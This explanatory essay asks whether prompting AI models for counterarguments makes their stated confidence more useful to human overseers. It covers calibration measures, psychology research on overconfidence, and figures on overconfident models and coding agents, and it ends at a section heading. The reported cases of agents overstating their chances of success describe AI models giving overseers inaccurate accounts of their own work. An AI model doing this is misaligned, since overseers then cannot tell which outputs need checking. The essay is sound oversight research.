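# Can generating counterarguments make AI systems honestly uncertain for human overseers?

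## What honest uncertainty is and how it is measured

An overseer of an AI system is the person who decides whether to accept, check or reject what the system produces. Suppose an overseer receives 100 answers from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has time to check only 40. If each answer comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be right, the overseer can check the 40 with the lowest estimates. This helps only if wrong answers tend to get low estimates, which is often not the case.

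People have a similar problem. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), the psychologists Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff cited experiments in which people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they had called absolutely certain. They then tried to reduce this overconfidence by having people write down reasons their answers might be wrong. Researchers now ask language models for such reasons, called counterarguments, in the prompt (the text the model receives), or train models to produce them. The question is whether producing counterarguments makes a model's uncertainty honest, and whether this helps the overseer make better decisions. Both answers depend on what "honest" means and how it is measured.

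### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is the probability, given as a number or in words, that a person or model assigns to its own answer being right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Koriat and colleagues call people well calibrated if, over the long run, the share of right answers at each stated probability equals that probability, so that 80% of the answers given at 0.8 are right. Mean stated confidence minus the share of right answers measures overconfidence if the difference is positive and underconfidence if it is negative.

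An average can hide a lot. A model that is 20 points too sure on half its answers and 20 points too unsure on the other half has an overconfidence of zero. Researchers therefore often report the expected calibration error (ECE), for which they sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and take the size of the gap in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b-\bar y_b\rvert$$

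Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, p̄_b their mean stated confidence and y̅_b the share that are right. ECE depends somewhat on the bins, so small differences between papers mean little. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 models, used ten bins. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used eleven, keeping the last for answers with a stated confidence of exactly 1.

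A larger problem with ECE is that it does not measure discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who guesses at random between two options and says 50% every time has a perfect ECE. Those numbers are accurate but useless for deciding which answers to check. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

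### The Brier score

One older measure covers both properties. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by their mean squared error:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

where p_i is the stated confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The score rewards candour, which one can see by supposing that an answerer believes its answer has probability q of being right and states p. Its expected score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², and this equals (p−q)² + q(1−q). The second piece does not depend on what the answerer states, and the first vanishes only when p equals q. Exaggeration makes the score worse on average, and so does false modesty. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

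In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. If the answerer uses only a limited set of values P_k, each on n_k answers of which a share ȳ_k are right, and ȳ is the share right overall, then

$$B=\bar y(1-\bar y)+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-\bar y_k)^2-\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2$$

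The first term is base-rate uncertainty, which Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain as the score of a judge who knows only the overall share of right answers and states that share every time. The second term is calibration error. The third, resolution, measures discrimination, or how much the share of right answers differs between confidence levels. Higher resolution lowers the score.

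The three parts can be very unequal in real data. When Koriat and colleagues gave 68 people two-choice general-knowledge questions under ordinary instructions, the parts were 0.233, 0.022 and 0.009, for a Brier score of 0.246. Someone who picked at random and always stated 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Nearly all of the score came from how often people were right, with little from how well they judged themselves, so a lower Brier score may just mean that someone knew more answers. The parts are also very unstable in small samples, and Siegert notes that they no longer add up exactly to the original score when researchers round continuous numbers into bins.

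### Three reporters

Suppose an overseer receives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whatever confidence the reporter states. Reporter A states a confidence of 0.9 every time, and Reporter B states 0.7 every time. Reporter C states 0.9 on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.4 on the other 40, of which 16 are right. The overseer checks every answer with a stated confidence below 0.8 and accepts the rest.

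| Reporter | Overconfidence | Brier score | Uncertainty + calibration error − resolution | Answers to check | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 + 0.04 − 0 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 + 0 − 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 + 0 − 0.06 | 40 | 6 |

The overseer misses all 30 of A's errors. B is perfectly calibrated, but the overseer would have to check all 100 of its answers, and there isn't time for that. With C, the overseer checks 40 answers, catches 24 errors and misses 6. Going from A to B removed all the overconfidence without helping the overseer identify which answers were wrong. A method that only makes a model sound less sure may likewise reduce overconfidence without making the model's confidence more useful for finding errors.

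If C inflated its numbers to 0.99 on the 60 answers and 0.85 on the 40, its Brier score would rise to 0.24, worse than B's, and every error would pass a threshold of 0.8. But an overseer who knew C's record could raise the threshold to 0.9 and be exactly as well off as before. Past results are enough to correct miscalibration of this kind, but they cannot correct A, because it gives every answer the same number and no rescaling can separate them.

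Something like the step from A to B happens with real models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that edit software over many steps. They asked GPT-5.2-Codex how likely a proposed fix was to work, then asked again, telling it to look for bugs first. Its estimates fell by 0.11 on the fixes that worked and by 0.12 on those that failed. ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

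### Two requirements of honesty

Calibration and discrimination both compare a model's stated confidence with the truth. Honesty in the ordinary sense also requires saying what one believes. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "factual" calibration, in which a model's expressed confidence matches its accuracy, from "faithful" calibration, in which it matches the model's own uncertainty. Stated confidence that is calibrated in the second sense is faithful uncertainty, even if the model's own uncertainty is inaccurate.

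Stated confidence can be faithful but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20 and say it is certain, which is faithful but badly overconfident. Reporter B might have the opposite fault. If B gave the same answer every time to some questions and a different answer every time to others, a flat 0.7 could be well calibrated overall without reflecting how confident the model was in any one answer. That 0.7 would probably stay accurate only while the mix of questions stayed the same.

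To measure faithfulness, Liu and colleagues break a response into assertions and have another model rate from 0 to 1 how decisively the response makes each one ("possibly born in 1961" would rate lower than "born in 1961"). They then draw 20 further responses to the same question and compute the share that agree with the assertion. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between the decisiveness rating and this share. Most models score poorly unless they are carefully prompted. But this method infers the model's own uncertainty from agreement among repeated responses, which is only one of several ways to estimate it.

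### How researchers obtain a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. An evaluator can request an answer and a probability together, or request the probability after the model has answered. Tian and colleagues tried both. They also let models choose among phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. Asking requires no access to the model's internals, which companies often keep private.

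Another way to measure uncertainty is to read the model's token probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can look up the probabilities of the letters A to D where the answer comes and divide each by their sum. Michael and colleagues found a problem with this method when the model reasons in writing first. If its reasoning ends "therefore the answer should be: C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, so its probability reflects that sentence more than any doubt about the question.

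Repeated sampling avoids that difficulty. Researchers put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in its output, and use the share of responses that agree as the measure of confidence. This works on closed models but takes more computation, since every sample is another full answer. Its weakness is that a misconception the model repeats in every sample gets a high confidence score.

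Methods of measuring a model's confidence can differ in how well they separate correct answers from errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three signals from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet. Confidence requested afterwards had an AUROC of 0.92 and 0.96, and agreement with three further samples had 0.77 and 0.79. On four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three samples repeated the mistake. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

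The order is different for other models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 paper on Gemma 3 4B, describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In these models, the spread of the token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. For the larger chat models of 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.07 for stated confidence and 0.14 for the sampled estimates.

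The wording of the question also affects the confidence a model states. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent terms, for instance as the chance of being wrong. The stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. For the overseer with 100 answers, four to nine would move to a different pile.

### How overconfident current models are

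Models are moderately overconfident on ordinary test questions and much more overconfident on long tasks. Michael and colleagues found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In Kaddour and colleagues' study of agents, those using GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success for their finished work 73% of the time but succeeded 35% of the time, and those using Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, another 2026 paper, reports that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five of its benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

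The calibration of newer models varies greatly from task to task, as studies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether portraits were photographs or AI images. Sol's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer questions from a folder of financial documents. When Sol was given only the documents it needed, its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong. Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, which is very close to what Reporter A does. In the same test, Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated on its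 answers at 90 or above.

The widest gap between estimated and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a model version called Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its mean estimate was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50% on every problem. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates favours those where it overestimates its chances, so the gap might well be smaller on a list someone else chose.

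A perfectly calibrated model can have a worse Brier score than a random guesser. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367 on 200 four-choice questions, and reported that five of the 15 models did worse than "calibrated-random" guessing, which scores 0.1875. But Reporter B, with perfect calibration and 70 right answers in 100, scores 0.21 and would also do worse than the guesser. The guesser scores better because being wrong three times in four is more predictable than being right seven times in ten. However, base-rate uncertainty can never exceed 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score at 0.367, must have a large calibration error.

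Overconfidence is only loosely related to discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Sol Ultra's estimates were poor, but they had an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start at the top of its list. Kim and colleagues compared each model's mean confidence on right answers with its mean on wrong ones. For most of the 14 models they tested in June 2026, the two were within 2 points of each other. For Sol and Fable 5, a month later, mean confidence was about 9 points higher on right answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a 2026 case study, tested six models on a single task of guessing authors' ages. For five of them, confidence was either uninformative or higher on wrong answers. With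 three of the six, an overseer who checked the low-confidence answers and trusted the rest would have trusted the answers more likely to be wrong.

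## The case that counterarguments restore neglected evidence

The oldest argument for asking people for counterarguments is that people are overconfident because they leave out evidence they already have, and will judge better if someone makes them look for it. Koriat and colleagues, for example, asked whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Someone may lean towards Rome at once because the name sounds Latin. They then search their memory for facts that fit Rome, find one or two, and feel sure, without recalling whatever they know that points to India.

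If overconfidence comes from neglecting contrary evidence, asking people for a reason against their answer should reduce it. Asking for a reason in favour should change nothing, because people already think of those. Contrary evidence should also be stronger, on average, when the answer is wrong, so considering it should lower confidence most on wrong answers. That would improve discrimination as well as calibration, so an overseer could better use confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

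Koriat and colleagues compared this explanation with a simpler one, that people have an accurate feeling of doubt but are bad at turning it into a number. A training study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave the simpler explanation some support. They trained 12 people over 11 sessions of 200 questions, with feedback after each session, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. This suggests that people had learned to give lower numbers. But the improvement did not carry over to tasks with different content, so Koriat and colleagues suspected that people were also using their evidence badly. They looked for a remedy that would work without feedback.

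### Listing every reason

In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, volunteers answered two-choice questions under ordinary instructions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0.5 to 1. They then received ten more questions of matched difficulty, each with a table for listing reasons for and against both answers. They spent about three minutes per question writing down anything they could think of, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. They chose an answer and stated their confidence only after filling in the table. The analysis included 68 people.

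Overconfidence fell from 0.091 to 0.028 and calibration error from 0.022 to 0.005. The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. All three changes were statistically significant, and Koriat and colleagues described the calibration as among the best they had seen. Overconfidence fell proportionally about as much as it did after 11 sessions of training.

Nearly two thirds of the reduction in overconfidence came from people getting more answers right. The share of right answers rose by 0.040, from 0.629 to 0.669, while mean confidence fell by only 0.023, from 0.720 to 0.697. This fits the theory quite well, since a fairer search of memory should also help people choose. But the rise in right answers was not significant. If it was luck, the true reduction in overconfidence was much smaller, from 0.091 to about 0.068.

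The 0.037 improvement in the Brier score can be broken down in the same way, with 0.017 coming from lower calibration error, 0.012 from lower base-rate uncertainty and 0.009 from higher resolution (the parts add up to slightly more because of rounding). Resolution, the part an overseer needs most, doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but this change wasn't significant either, so this result is encouraging but inconclusive.

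The design also allows other explanations for the improvement. Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Some could also have come from extra effort, since three minutes of writing is a lot of work for one trivia question.

### One reason at a time

The second experiment dealt with both of these worries. Koriat and colleagues recruited 200 people, who answered 30 questions under ordinary instructions and then 30 more with an added task. After choosing an answer, and before stating their confidence, one group wrote the best reason supporting their answer, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each. The table shows each group's results under ordinary instructions and with the added task, along with the results of the first experiment. An asterisk marks a significant change.

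| Task | People | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 68 | 0.629 → 0.669 | 0.720 → 0.697* | 0.091 → 0.028* | 0.022 → 0.005* |
| One supporting reason | 66 | 0.624 → 0.622 | 0.722 → 0.716 | 0.098 → 0.094 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 55 | 0.638 → 0.653 | 0.713 → 0.704 | 0.074 → 0.052 | 0.015 → 0.009* |
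| One reason of each kind | 68 | 0.645 → 0.646 | 0.712 → 0.703 | 0.067 → 0.057 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, which is probably the paper's best evidence for the neglect view. The people who did this had also answered the ordinary questions first and written a reason for every answer, yet they didn't improve, so neither practice nor effort seems to be enough. One would expect this if people come up with supporting reasons without being asked.

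Writing a contradicting reason significantly reduced calibration error. It also reduced overconfidence, from 0.074 to 0.052, but not significantly. People found the task hard. Of the 66 who began in this group, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration remained significant with them included. The researchers took the difficulty as a sign of how strongly people favour their own answers. Other psychologists have since argued that finding it hard to think of contradicting reasons can itself make people more confident.

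The group that wrote one reason of each kind did not improve significantly, which is surprising if supporting reasons do nothing and contradicting reasons help. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group were often just qualifications of the supporting ones. To test whether it mattered that people had already chosen an answer, they had another 44 people write a reason for each answer before choosing. These people did not improve either. Koriat and colleagues suggested that writing even one supporting reason may be enough to establish the bias, unless people go on to look for every contrary reason they can find.

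Alternatively, writing both kinds of reason and writing only a contradicting one may well have had the same small effect. Calibration error fell by 0.006 in both groups. Only one of the changes was significant, but Koriat and colleagues compared each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other group. If the effects were the same, the much larger effect in the first experiment still needs explaining. The obvious candidate is that people there wrote roughly three reasons per question and had to consider reasons for and against both answers.

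### Which reasons people used

The written reasons from the first experiment give a more direct view of what went into people's confidence. Koriat and colleagues had usable strength ratings from 62 people. Over ten questions, these people gave an average of 18.3 reasons for an answer and 13.4 against one, and they rated the first reason for an answer as slightly stronger than the first reason against.

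Koriat and colleagues then added up the strengths of the reasons in each cell of the table and correlated the totals with confidence. Confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56) and of those against the rejected answer (0.37). It was unrelated to the reasons for the rejected answer (0.03) and to those against the chosen one (0.00). Counting the reasons instead gave similar results, with weak negative correlations of −0.06 and −0.07 for the contrary reasons.

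A simple model shows what to expect if people weighed the evidence evenly. Suppose the strength of the case for each answer varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, people choose the answer with the stronger case, and their confidence rises linearly with the difference between the two. Confidence would then have a correlation of 0.5 with the strength of the case for the chosen answer and −0.5 with the strength of the case for the rejected one. Koriat and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 and 0.03. The comparison is rough because they pooled everyone's answers. People who rate all their reasons as strong may also state high confidence, which would raise both correlations and hide some of the weight they gave to contrary reasons. Even so, the gap between −0.5 and 0.03 is large enough to suggest that people mostly didn't use the contrary evidence on the page in front of them.

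Writing contrary reasons improves calibration, even though confidence doesn't depend on the number or strength of those reasons. Koriat and colleagues argued that these two results come from different comparisons. Having to write contrary reasons makes people less confident overall than they are under ordinary instructions. But within the reasons task, people still judge how sure to be of each answer by the support for it.

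If that is correct, asking for counterarguments only partly corrects the neglect. The full neglect view implies that contrary evidence enters the judgement and lowers confidence where that evidence is strong. Koriat and colleagues describe something closer to the step from Reporter A to Reporter B, who became less sure of everything by the same amount. Confidence would also drop generally if people simply took the request as a hint that they were wrong. Koriat and colleagues had asked people for the probability that their chosen answer was right. They thought that asking for the probability that it was wrong might lead people to rely on the contrary reasons, but they did not test this.

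### Making people look at the other answer

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, report that other researchers had difficulty replicating these results, citing Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982) and Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka (1992). By 2007 there were also explanations of overconfidence that did not involve biased search. One is that psychologists pick unusually tricky questions. Another is random error. If people's inner sense of probability is accurate but the number they state is noisy, noise will have pushed up many of their highest numbers, and fewer of those answers will be right than the numbers imply. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) concluded from a review of existing data that these two causes together were enough to explain overconfidence.

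Sieck and colleagues thought that people neglect evidence in a slightly different way. They proposed that one of the two answers feels more familiar, and people search memory for an explanation of why that answer is true. The explanation usually seems good, so they become confident without considering how well they could explain the other answer. On this account, the remedy is to make people evaluate the other answer, and they don't need to argue against their own.

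To test this, Sieck and colleagues gave 184 students a quiz on personal finance. One question was about which type of car insurance covers damage to your own car after an accident you caused. Some students saw the right answer, collision insurance, next to a plausible wrong answer (liability insurance, which 35% of high-school students had chosen in an earlier version of the quiz). Others saw it next to a less plausible one (comprehensive insurance, chosen by 10.5%). In the usual procedure, students picked an answer and said how sure they were. In the alternative procedure, they picked an answer, then saw each answer on its own and rated how likely it was to be true, as if it were the only one. Other students did versions of these tasks without picking an answer first.

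Rating the answers separately reduced students' confidence and overconfidence without significantly affecting how many questions they got right. It also made their confidence respond more to difficulty. Sieck and colleagues measured how much accuracy and confidence changed between questions with plausible and implausible distractors, in standard deviations of the change. Under the usual procedure, accuracy changed by 0.68 but confidence by only 0.15. When students rated the answers separately, accuracy changed by 0.66 and confidence by 0.67. This is closer to what an overseer needs than anything in the 1980 paper, because confidence fell on the questions students more often got wrong.

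Part of the effect is arithmetic, however. The two separate ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so Sieck and colleagues divided the rating of the chosen answer by the sum of both. A student who gave 90% to the chosen answer and 40% to the other would get a confidence of 90/130, or 69%, a number the student never stated. The researchers therefore combined the evidence, not the students, but this isn't really a flaw, since the student would not otherwise have made the 40% judgement. Ratings like these were common. In the version where students picked an answer first, they gave more than 25% to the less favoured answer in 23% of the cases where they had given more than 75% to the other.

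So the experiment supports the claim that people neglect the other answer, but gives less support to the claim that they need counterarguments, because no participant wrote down any reasons. Koriat and colleagues believed the problem was a bias towards reasons for one's favourite answer. Sieck and colleagues point out that, if this were true, merely drawing attention to the other answer should not be expected to remove the bias.

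### Other biases

Psychologists have tried the same remedy, usually called "consider the opposite", on many other errors of judgement. It asks people to think through how the opposite of their judgement could be true. If people generally neglect contrary possibilities, this instruction should help with much more than trivia questions.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think we would have expected an outcome once we know it. In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff had people read descriptions of scientific experiments. Those who were told the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to replicate, than people who only imagined the same results. Asking people to explain how the experiment could have turned out the opposite way reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Effort again seems not to explain the improvement, since Koriat and colleagues mention earlier work by Fischhoff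 in which urging people to work harder, or warning them about the bias, did not reduce it.

Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart found something similar with professionals in 1988. They gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct and then stated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Fewer showed hindsight bias when they first had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right. In a review of the field, Roese and Vohs (2012) concluded that considering other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce the bias. They name overconfidence as one consequence of hindsight bias, which gives some reason to think the two errors are related.

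The replications here test hindsight bias more than the remedy for it. FORRT, an open-science organisation, keeps a public atlas of replications, and its entry for the 1977 paper, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists a single successful replication. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the first of the original experiments with 608 people and found a hindsight bias effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The entry lists nothing on the instruction to explain the opposite result. Even the bias does not always replicate. For Fischhoff's original 1975 experiments, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures, including a preregistered one from 2025, in which the researchers committed to their methods before collecting data.

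A rival to the neglect view is that people would judge fairly if they tried to. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested the two views against each other in two experiments with 150 people in all. One examined how people evaluate new evidence about a social issue they already have views on, and the other how they choose questions to test an impression of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is useful evidence against the idea that people just do what they think the experimenter wants, because asking them to be fair makes the experimenter's wishes even plainer. However, the experiments measured bias, not whether people's stated confidence matched how often they were right. A close replication of the comparison is hard to find.

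People may not have to consider the opposite outcome in particular. Hirt and Markman had people explain either one or two possible outcomes of an event, then judge how likely various outcomes were. Their 1995 paper reported that explaining a second outcome reduced bias even if it wasn't the opposite of the first, provided that people found it plausible. They also found that people who had explained two outcomes went on to think of others on their own. This fits well with the account Sieck and colleagues gave later. The benefit would come from no longer looking at a single possibility, and an implausible counterargument written only because someone asked for it should do little.

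Two further experiments extended the remedy to forecasts and estimates. In 1985, Hoch asked business students to predict how their own job searches would go and compared their forecasts with what happened. Students who wrote down reasons why an event might not happen made more accurate forecasts, while writing down reasons why it might happen didn't improve accuracy. Koriat and colleagues had found the same asymmetry. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the pull that a number has on a later estimate even when it is a poor guide. They asked car experts to estimate the value of a used car after considering a figure that was either too high or too low. The figure had less influence on experts who first had to give reasons against it. This experiment again measured bias. The high and low groups' estimates moved closer together, but that doesn't show that either group came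 closer to the right price.

All of these studies predate preregistration in psychology, and some of the effects are probably smaller than first reported. Together they make it plausible that people often neglect contrary possibilities and that a specific instruction helps more than a general appeal. But only Hoch checked people's judgements against what actually happened.

### Averaging two estimates from one person

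People who weigh counterarguments badly can still get some use out of them if they combine their estimates by a fixed rule instead of their own judgment. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed that people make an estimate, think of reasons it might be wrong, make a second estimate, and average the two. Averaging different people's estimates is known to improve accuracy because their errors partly cancel. Herzog and Hertwig hoped that someone who had thought of reasons against their first estimate would make a different error in the second, and so get some of the same benefit alone.

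The second estimate does not have to be good. Say the first estimate is too high by an amount e, and the second is off by d, counting errors that are too low as negative. The average is then off by (e + d)/2, and this is closer to the truth than the first estimate whenever

$$-3e < d < e$$

If the right answer is 100 and the first estimate is 110, averaging it with any second estimate between 70 and 110 will reduce the error. A second estimate of 80 is twice as far off as the first, but the average is 95, which halves the error.

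Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel for the dates of 40 historical events between the 16th and 19th centuries. Afterwards, 51 of them estimated the dates again without further instruction. The other 50 were told to assume their first estimate was off, think of a few reasons why, decide whether these reasons made it too high or too low, and make a new estimate. Averaging each person's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% in the group with the instruction and by 0.3% in the other. Averaging the first estimate with that of another, randomly chosen person would have reduced the error by 7.1%. The two groups also had different incentives, so Herzog and Hertwig tested 50 more people who had the same incentives as the instructed group but no instruction. Averaging reduced their error by only 0.7%.

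White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no advantage for the instruction. They attribute the difference in results to how Herzog and Hertwig measured improvement, which was to take the median of a person's improvements across 40 questions. People without the instruction repeated their first estimate exactly on 20% of the questions, where averaging changes nothing. Those zeros fell between the gains and the losses, so 29 of the 51 people had a median improvement of zero. People with the instruction almost never repeated an estimate. White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before averaging with their median error after it. On this measure, the error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 to about 126.

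Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*. They accepted that the advantage depends on the measure of accuracy, but not that the new measure was better. They argued that people's reluctance to change their minds is a real fact about them, and that an instruction that overcomes it deserves the credit. This is reasonable, but it helps their case only if the changes make people more accurate, and a gain that appears on one sensible measure and vanishes on another is weak evidence of that.

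*The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports a much larger set of experiments relevant to the third step of Herzog and Hertwig's instruction. In nine preregistered studies, 8,465 people each made two different guesses about quantities such as the percentage of survey respondents who preferred politics to sports. Before the second guess, half of them had to say whether their first had been too high or too low, whereas Herzog and Hertwig's students only had to think about this.

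Gaertig and Simmons explain why asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low might not help, even though it makes them consider how they were wrong. If someone makes a second guess without thinking about the first, and the first happened to be unusually high, the second will probably be lower and averaging the two will help. But someone who has to pick a direction may not know which is right, because the first guess was already their best, and may then move away from it more or less at random. In a simulation, averaging beat the first guess 64% of the time when people guessed afresh, and 44% when they picked a direction at random.

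In the experiments, the question made people more likely to move further in the direction they had already gone. For most questions whose right answer was not extreme, this reduced the benefit of averaging and sometimes eliminated or reversed it. For questions with extreme answers, the benefit grew. Gaertig and Simmons did not ask anyone for reasons, so we can't tell from their studies whether good counterarguments would have moved people in the right direction. There seems to be no preregistered replication of the full instruction that would settle this.

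## The case that people take the request as a hint or gain nothing from it

Asking people why their answer might be wrong gives them some reason to think that it is. The question itself may then lead them to state less confidence, whatever evidence they find. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) raised this possibility in *Categorical Confidence*, pointing out that people don't ordinarily list contrary reasons, so some may take the request as a hint to be less confident. Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had run the 1980 study with Koriat.

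A hint like this would help only people who were already overconfident. Fischhoff and colleagues worried that someone who had learned to state lower confidence on hard questions might become far too unsure on easy ones. A hint also gives no information about any particular answer, so confidence should fall about as much on right answers as on wrong ones, whereas under the neglect view it should fall mostly on wrong ones.

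Other sceptics doubt that asking people for counterarguments helps much. Several studies found no benefit, and some psychologists think overconfidence has causes that contrary reasons can't correct.

### A method without hints

Fischhoff and colleagues looked for a way to make people's confidence more accurate without suggesting whether to raise or lower it. They gave 175 people 50 two-choice questions on separate cards. People chose their answers and sorted the cards by how sure they felt into three, four, five or six piles, depending on their group. They then gave each pile a probability from 0.5 to 1. Sorting first let them compare questions and think about how sure they felt before choosing a number.

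Sorting made no difference. Overconfidence ranged from 0.109 in the three-pile group to 0.142 in the five-pile group, compared with 0.121 for 48 people who had answered the same questions without sorting in an earlier study. Calibration error was also almost identical, at 0.0235 with sorting and 0.0238 without. Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 59 people in small groups, with an experimenter there to make sure everyone followed the instructions, and found overconfidence of 0.139.

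Sorting made people claim certainty less often. They stated a probability of 1 for 17% of their answers, compared with 25% in the earlier study. But about a fifth of these answers were wrong in both studies. Evidently people can claim certainty less often without getting any better at knowing when to claim it, and a bare hint would probably have much the same effect.

However, nobody in these experiments wrote contrary reasons, so we can learn little from the results about whether such reasons work as a hint. The results fit equally well with a sceptic's argument that sorting failed because it contained no hint, and with the argument from a defender of contrary reasons that it failed because sorting cards doesn't make anyone look for evidence against their answers.

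### Whether people act on hints

A better test of the hint explanation is how people respond when told outright that they are probably too confident. *The Psychology of Confidence* is the final report on a three-year project at Perceptronics, the company whose research branch had carried out the 1980 study. It calls the hint explanation "artifactual" and gives two reasons not to worry much about it. People had taken no notice when researchers told them that others like them were overconfident, or when researchers explicitly allowed them to answer 0.5 whenever they were guessing, so they would probably ignore a hint that was only implied.

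This is a reasonable argument, but a general warning before a test is not the same as a request to doubt each answer in turn. Some people also act on what they know about overconfidence. In the same report, eight academic experts on confidence judgements answered 500 general-knowledge questions. They knew that people tend to be too sure, and they overcorrected, so their mean confidence was below their share of right answers. The report's main text says they were no better than untrained people at telling what they knew from what they didn't, while its summary of the original study describes them as somewhat more sensitive to difficulty, though still far from ideal. On either account, they had mostly just lowered their stated confidence, and they ended up with the underconfidence that Fischhoff and colleagues feared.

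In 1983, Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein tried to get people to consider contrary evidence without giving them a hint. Some people judged whether a single proposed answer to a question was true, while others chose between two answers. A second answer should prompt at least some search for contrary evidence, but it doesn't suggest that people should doubt themselves. According to Perceptronics, those who saw two answers were less overconfident and better calibrated. This supports the idea that people neglect alternatives, and a hint can't explain it. But the finding is of little practical use, because nearly all the earlier studies had used two-choice questions and people were still overconfident.

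### Studies that found no improvement

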